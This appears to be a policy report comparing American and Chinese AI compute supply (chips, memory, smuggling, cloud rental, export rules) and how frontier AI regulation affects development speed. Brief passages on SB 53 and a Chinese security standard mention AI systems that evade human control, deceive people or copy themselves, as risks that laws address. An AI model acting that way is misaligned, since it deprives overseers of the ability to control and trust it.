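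Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. Inc. Russia reported that in September 2026, leading Chinese developers were still training mainly on Nvidia hardware and using Chinese chips mostly to run finished models.

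China's chip buildout shows signs of speeding up. Huawei has moved the launch of its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would provide only about as much computing power as 80,000 Nvidia H100s.

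### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory repeatedly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies wired closely to the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. American rules have banned sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024.

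Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make this year will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which suits only some kinds of work, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It split Nvidia's advantage into two parts, which multiply:

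| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028, Huawei would have much less trouble getting memory, but its weaker processors would get less computing power out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

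The shortage is already raising prices. Chinese AI chip prices rose 20 to 50% in two months, according to a Reuters report relayed by CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Huawei's list price for a 950DT card rose above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the higher price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

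### Electricity and construction

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the United States about 4,300. This difference matters less than it seems to, because China's new AI chips would use little of its electricity. On a rough assumption of 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would need 3 gigawatts, or about a quarter of one percent of China's annual generation. Nvidia's 5.9 million would need about 12 gigawatts. If they all went to American data centres, they would use more than 2% of American generation, and the next year's chips would need at least as much again.

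China could therefore power many times more chips than it has, and cheap power makes less efficient chips easier to use. In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that China had spare grid capacity and the political will to build data centres quickly, but not enough chips to fill them.

American developers have the opposite problem. Huang's three-year estimate for an American data centre includes more than constructing the building. A large site also needs a grid connection, and the utility may first have to build lines, substations or power plants. Each of these can need its own permits and face local opposition. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site or building abroad.

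AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the United States will probably find enough electricity to avoid a serious bottleneck through 2028, but it gives no supporting figures. Delays in getting electricity would have to be very severe to cancel the American advantage in chips. If half of Nvidia's 2026 output sat idle for lack of electricity, the other half would still have about 13 times the computing power of Huawei's entire output that year.

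### Capital

American companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about twelve times as much in 2026 as Alibaba planned to invest over three years. Worldwide, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

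The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did, and that export controls made their computing power about 60% more expensive. By these estimates, Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much computing power as American companies.

Beijing could make up part of the difference with public money, and it has reorganised its technology bureaucracy to direct investment towards bottlenecks. But China can't buy EUV machines from ASML at any price, because ASML isn't allowed to sell them there. Money will help mainly where China can already expand, such as in memory factories and packaging, which joins dies and memory into a finished chip.

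### How Chinese companies get American chips

80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, smuggle others and rent the rest abroad.

**Legal sales.** ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought foreign chips with a combined computing power of about 460,000 H100e. Nvidia had weakened most of these chips to comply with American rules. In December 2025, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

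By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none of the chips had arrived because buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each, Financial Express reports. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong would add as much computing power as about 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Beijing's import restrictions have therefore held back China's computing power considerably. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just under the American export limits.

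**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with indictments and news reports alleging that nearly 300,000 H100e had gone missing or been diverted. It adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected cases, then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and sales per dealer. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch assumed was about a quarter, though it considered anything from 10 to 80% plausible.

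Trade records support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

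A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can get the equivalent of about a million H100 chips by renting from the cloud, more than from any other source. This is its least certain figure, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. Moonshot has been training its models mainly on computing power it rents overseas, although ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs.

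### What the 2026 rental rule changed

Renting access to advanced chips was largely legal until November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but it didn't mention renting.

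The new rule took effect on 19 November. A foreign data centre needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between them. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that report their shipments every month, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

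Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so it could still allow a lot of renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS also claims its 2023 rules already covered the practice. That claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice, and data-centre owners might challenge the rule in court.

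Moonshot is especially exposed to the loss of overseas computing power. If it lost all of it, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The same person thought its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

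Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to one of Reuters' sources. The delay is therefore weak evidence so far about the effect of the rental rule, though the rule could delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's next release will be a better test of the rule if BIS refuses the licences.

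### Why the published compute ratios differ

People who compare American and Chinese computing power may be counting all the chips in each country, the chips of a single developer or one year's production:

| US to China | What the ratio compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Number of chips at the end of 2025, ignoring how fast they are | CSIS |
| 5 to 1 | National shares of advanced chips in 2024 (75% and 15%) | AI Futures Project |
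| 5 or 10 to 1 | OpenAI's share of world compute and DeepSeek's | AI Futures Project |
| 9 to 1 | National compute | Parrack |
| 10 to 1 | Total national AI compute capacity | RAND, cited by WireScreen |
| 16 to 1 | National AI computing power in late 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| 25 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 50 to 1 | New computing power made by each country | 80,000 Hours |

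Estimates of the American lead could differ mostly because analysts treat smuggled and rented chips differently. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million by the end of 2025, which would give the United States a lead of about 13 to one. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings China's total to nearly 1.9 million and lowers the ratio to about nine to one. If Chinese companies also rent a million H100e from American owners, counting those as Chinese lowers the ratio to about five to one.

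This is a rough reconstruction, and the sources may have made their estimates differently, but it shows that ratios of five, nine and sixteen to one can all describe roughly the same situation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes both smuggled and rented chips from its figures for China, so ratios based on that data will be near the top of the range.

The production ratios are much higher because China gets so much of its computing power from American chips. They are the best guide to what would happen if the United States closed every Chinese route to those chips. The ratio of about five to one is more useful for judging what Chinese developers can do today, because a chip rented abroad trains a model just as well as one in Beijing. The November rule could push that ratio towards nine to one.

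"Made by each country" is also a loose description, since TSMC makes most of the American companies' advanced chips in Taiwan.

### Pooling and the best case for outbuilding

China doesn't need as much computing power as the whole United States to train the world's best model, because American chips are spread across several competing developers and many other uses. If Beijing put enough of its chips into one project, that project might keep up with the leading American developer.

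In an example from the AI Futures Project, China would have 15% of the world's computing power and put two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into a single national project. The United States would have 75%, five times China's share, but its leading project would have only 15 to 20%. Pooling would therefore leave China's project facing an American one with only 1.5 to two times as much computing power. The group considered this forecast cautious because it assumed that China would pool almost everything by 2027 while American companies barely pooled at all.

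The result is similar for the end of 2025. A Chinese project with two-thirds of the 1.9 million H100e in China would have had about 1.2 million, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI used. If China had also been able to pool the chips it rented abroad, the project could have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI.

CSIS argued that the right measure is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match American ones, rather than national totals. It thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

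The AI Futures Project accepts that concentration matters, so the two disagree mainly about how much concentration is enough. If a certain number of chips is enough to build a dangerous or decisive system, China could reach that number by pooling its chips, even if it has far fewer in total than the United States. But if the leader keeps using more chips to build more capable systems, a project with half as many will probably stay behind. CSIS also expects pooling to fail eventually, because it thinks a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030.

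Enough computing power to match one American training run would not be enough for China to match an American research programme, because most research compute goes to experiments. A national project would also have to take its chips from companies that use them to serve customers. Chinese data centres hold a mix of Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips and smuggled hardware that Nvidia won't repair, and these are hard to use together on one model.

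Since 2022, Beijing has been trying to pool computing power through a national network that resembles an electricity grid. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, which CSIS equates to only about 75,000 H100s. CSIS suspects that Beijing may have set a modest public target to avoid provoking Washington. Still, in late 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot were each looking for their own chips, which suggests that the government had not yet brought the leading developers together.

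The best case for outbuilding therefore depends on several Chinese strengths working at once. The state would order companies to share their chips, local governments would build large sites within months, and abundant electricity would make up for the chips' inefficiency. Huawei's networks would have to link the chips into one working system. This could plausibly give China one project roughly as large as those in the United States for a year or two. But a country can pool its existing chips only once, while Nvidia will produce more computing power in 2026 than the world bought in the previous four years.

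More efficient methods could let China do more with the chips it has. CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need less hardware, and DeepSeek has shown that its researchers are good at this. The AI Futures Project replies that such methods quickly leak to competitors. American developers can then use them on many more chips. An efficiency gain would help China overtake the United States only if American laboratories couldn't copy it, or if it worked much better on Chinese hardware.

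### Why the 2030s could be different

Chip supply will probably limit China's AI buildout for the rest of this decade. Epoch AI tested an optimistic scenario in which China's total memory production reaches 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and 30% of it goes to high-bandwidth memory. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips that year. That would be more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

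In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold twice as many transistors in the same area, even if SMIC can't make the transistors any smaller. Huawei will use the technique in phone chips first and plans to bring it to its AI chips in 2030. It hopes that by 2031 the stacked chips will be as dense as chips made with a far more advanced process. Nvidia, whose transistors are already smaller than Huawei's, is expected to start stacking in 2028.

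Large chips are much harder to stack because they are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half the phone stacks would succeed but only one or two in a hundred of the AI stacks. Testing dies before joining them would avoid some of this waste, but the difference shows how far Huawei still has to go from a phone to a data centre.

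American export controls don't cover most of the machines for joining the layers, and China already has large packaging companies. If LogicFolding works, the United States might extend its controls to those machines, but it would probably need help from the European companies that make them.

The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls as loosely as it has so far, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. It also warns that weak enforcement could reduce the American lead to almost nothing by 2030. Epoch AI's later production estimates make 2030 look too early if China relies on chips it makes itself, but it might nearly catch up sooner by importing or renting chips.

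Electricity and construction will matter much more once China can make enough good chips. China could then fill new data centres as fast as it built them, while American companies waited for permits and power lines. Robots could increase this advantage. If AI-controlled robots learn to build factories and power plants, a country with more factories could make more robots, which would then build more factories. Nobody knows when robots will be good enough for this, but China's large manufacturing base would give it a strong start. The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if the most rapid AI progress came in the 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028.

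### Signs that the balance is changing

Memory production is the first thing to watch. If CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month well before 2028, with few defects, Huawei will be able to make far more chips than Epoch AI expects. Falling prices for Ascend cards would be an early sign that the shortage was easing. A Chinese EUV machine making chips in volume before 2030 would matter even more, because it would also remove the limit on quality.

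Training results will show whether the chips work well together. Chan told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the real benchmark will be how Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips perform. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. A leading DeepSeek or Zhipu model trained entirely on domestic chips would be much stronger evidence than Huawei's announced specifications.

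Signs that China was pooling its chips would include a government order giving one laboratory other companies' chips, or a single working cluster of several hundred thousand chips. The licences that BIS grants or refuses after 17 February will show how much rented computing power Chinese developers can keep.

The warning sign in the United States would be large numbers of new chips sitting in warehouses because data centres lacked the power to run them. If that lasted a year or two while Chinese chip production grew quickly, it would be a serious possibility that China could outbuild the United States.

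## How much regulation slows AI development in each country

The laws in force in late 2026 give little evidence that Chinese developers face fewer rules than American ones, or that American rules cause long delays. The argument that China could win by taking less care assumes both. American states require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, which probably delays them by days. China makes companies pass a government review before they launch a chatbot to the public. But American legislators are now proposing much stricter rules, some of which could cause delays of months.

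### Rules on building models and rules on using them

Rules on building frontier models, such as mandatory safety tests, apply to a handful of very large companies and can delay the next model. Rules on using AI apply to the hospitals, banks and employers that put it to work, and can slow its spread through the economy without delaying the frontier at all. (Permits for data centres are a separate matter, because they limit how many chips a company can run.)

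A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models but still let them regulate how people use them, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that rules on using AI threaten America's position more than required safety tests do, because China hopes to win by adopting AI faster. A giant company can easily pay for a safety test, but a small business might never adopt AI if it fears breaking a complicated law.

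One industry estimate of the cost of state AI laws is also mostly about AI use. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, calculated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the speed of frontier research.

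### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve an AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

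By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. No official has to approve the summary, and there is no waiting period. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Every three months, it normally sends the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

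New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same two thresholds and similar reporting requirements. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the largest must register with the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is very little for a company that spends billions on training. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Developers will have to track three sets of deadlines, though they can probably reuse much of the material.

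Colorado's 2024 AI Act was written to regulate the use of AI instead. It would have required businesses to assess high-risk systems for discrimination every year and to tell people when AI helped make decisions about them. Alexander used this law as his example of a rule that could do real harm, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department moved to join the suit, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one.

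Colorado's new law covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. From January 2027, businesses must tell people when they use automated tools for these decisions, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state's attorney general can't enforce the law until a federal court has ruled on a request that xAI has yet to file. The law could still burden small businesses because it doesn't exempt them, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

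### Federal orders and the attempt to override state laws

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), Trump signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

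An executive order can't repeal a state law, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration's later attempts, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, were not statutes either. Federal pressure can still work without one, since Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled.

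The US federal government's testing programme is voluntary. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on frontier models because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. That version would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

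The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places the 30 days before a developer shares the model with its first trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The programme covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the order bars its use to create a mandatory licence. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

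That month, the heads of the main American AI companies also signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Voluntary measures can still cause delay if companies fear the consequences of refusing, and the June ban on two Anthropic models gave them reason to fear those consequences.

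### Testing Alexander's arithmetic

Alexander estimated what laws such as SB 53 would cost from the budgets of two non-profits that test AI models. He put METR's budget at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at about $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

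People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could train a model with ten times China's compute before these rules, the extra 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times (10 / 1.02).

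The result depends partly on his guess about GPT-6. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. Testing at $25 million would have been 5% of that, but 0.5% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute that year. But the largest developers were already publishing safety plans before SB 53, so the law added less than the full cost of the work.

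Alexander's figure of one to two years for a tenfold compute advantage makes it possible to convert these percentages into time. If M is the number of months that a tenfold advantage is worth and a rule raises training costs by a fraction c, the time lost is

M × log10(1 + c)

The starting advantage cancels out, so it doesn't matter here whether America has five times China's compute or sixteen times. With M between 12 and 24 months, the results are:

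| Increase in training cost | What remains of a tenfold advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

This assumes that a developer pays for safety by buying less compute. A company that can raise more money instead would lose less time, so Alexander's conclusion holds up well for rules that mainly cost money, even if they cost several times what he estimated.

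This doesn't hold for rules that make developers wait, because a one-month wait takes a month however rich the company is. By the same formula, a one-month wait does as much harm as a cost increase of 10 to 21%, and a three-month wait does as much as an increase of 33 to 78%. Alexander's sources included some delay in their 1%, but if a model takes six months to develop, 1% is only about two days.

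How much a wait slows research depends on where it comes in the process:

- **During the developer's own tests.** A 30-day government review could cost almost nothing if it runs while the company is testing the model anyway.
- **Before public release.** Customers get each model a month late and the company loses revenue. But its researchers can already use the model and start on the next one, so the delay doesn't grow from one generation to the next.
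- **Before internal use or the next training run.** These delays add up. A developer that makes three major models a year, and waits 30 days after each before starting the next, loses about three months every year.

Sacks's "FDA for AI" would impose the second kind of wait if it controlled only releases. The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to adopt is closer to the third kind, because it would stop a company from using a new model to improve future ones.

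### Stricter rules now before Congress

Several proposals go well beyond the laws that Alexander priced:

- The House draft from June would require independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
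- A Senate draft would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bill that Anthropic is promoting would leave such a decision to a federal judge. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report a danger to the Commerce Department, which would then take the evidence to court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.
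- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

Regular audits would mostly take money and staff time. Emergency powers would have little effect on companies until an official used them, but could then stop a company for as long as the danger lasted. The proposed pause would have no fixed length and could use up the whole American lead if China kept developing AI.

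Ted Cruz, who warned against European-style rules in 2025, is one of three senators who negotiated the Senate draft. Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

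Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those audits could affect research speed more than anything in SB 53, depending on whether a company could file them afterward or would have to wait for them before letting a new model help build its successor.

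### What studies of other industries found

Economists have good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, but most of it concerns small companies. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that start when a company reaches 50 employees. They found that companies just below the threshold were unusually unlikely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring extra duties. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimated that the rules acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. The rules mostly reduced incremental improvements and did little to discourage radical inventions.

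The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared because of the law, and the number of new ones fell by half.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture investment in young European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These were early results, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

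Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated.

These effects would probably be much weaker among frontier developers. A French company could avoid the rules by staying at 49 employees, but an AI developer can't stay below 10^26 calculations and remain at the frontier for long. The GDPR made app makers with little revenue pay lawyers or redesign their products, an expense that would be tiny for OpenAI or Google. It also restricted personal data, which many apps depended on for income, while SB 53 doesn't restrict the data, chips or methods that developers use.

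Medical devices are a closer comparison for a law that required approval before release. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied American approvals of high-risk devices. The first company to bring a new kind of device to regulators waited 34% longer than the first company to follow it, a difference of 7.2 months. Regulators had to work out how to judge the new device, and the follower benefited from what they had learned.

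If AI regulators behaved like medical regulators, approval would delay the leading developer most, and that developer is American. If its approval took seven months longer than a follower's, the difference would be as large as most estimates of the American lead. But medical trials take far longer than most tests of AI models, and a Chinese follower would benefit from American regulators' experience only if it applied for American approval.

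### Europe and the effect of capital

Europe has strict technology laws and few leading AI developers, as opponents of regulation often point out. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The EU's AI Act can't explain most of Europe's weakness that year, because the EU passed it in 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The GDPR and the expectation of new rules might have contributed.

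Europe also had far less capital. *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report by the former central banker Mario Draghi, found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Draghi blamed regulation too, and these causes are hard to separate because heavy rules can discourage investors.

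Britain is a useful comparison because it had left the EU and had no frontier AI law in 2024. It attracted $4.5 billion of private AI investment that year, compared with $109 billion in the United States, according to Stanford. Britain wasn't subject to the AI Act, but it still had no independent company that could compete with OpenAI. Its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014. But Britain had kept most of the GDPR, so its example is weak evidence about European regulation as a whole.

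California's SB 53 has been the strictest frontier AI law in force in the United States since January 2026, and investors have not left the state. California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article describes this as both about 90% of the national total and three times as much as all other states combined, which would be about 75%. Half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. American frontier models also improved unusually quickly in the second half of 2026. SB 53 may have slowed them slightly, but a large effect seems unlikely given that pace.

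The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than SB 53. A company whose model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, must notify the European Commission. It must normally also assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The company doesn't need a licence. These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

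European rules have sometimes delayed the release of AI products in Europe more than their development. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised privacy concerns. Google kept improving the model in the meantime. A company could lose customers during such a delay while continuing its research.

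### Whether Chinese developers face fewer rules

China's main AI regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Providers must respect intellectual property, protect personal data, prevent discrimination and uphold "core socialist values". They must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which regulators have taken to include most public chatbots.

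A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, shows what companies test. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A company prepares:

1. At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable.
2. At least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
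3. At least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as politics, history and religion. It may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled, so a company can't pass by making the model avoid every such subject.

The standard also warned about models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for these dangers. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

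Registration can take months. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving official approval. The rules were new then, so later applicants may have moved faster. But in 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the company had failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. By the end of that year, the CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them in 2024, so registration did not stop companies from entering the market.

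Chinese regulation probably delays mostly a company's first launch. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Chinese models must pass safety and content reviews before release, but that the rules don't cover later changes. A company may therefore be able to improve a registered chatbot without repeating the whole process. The article also cites industry observers who think many Chinese laboratories have too little compute for extensive safety training and concentrate on raw capability. A chip shortage could make Chinese developers less careful even where the law is strict.

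Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that users can see or hear and hidden information in the file. This affects products more than research.

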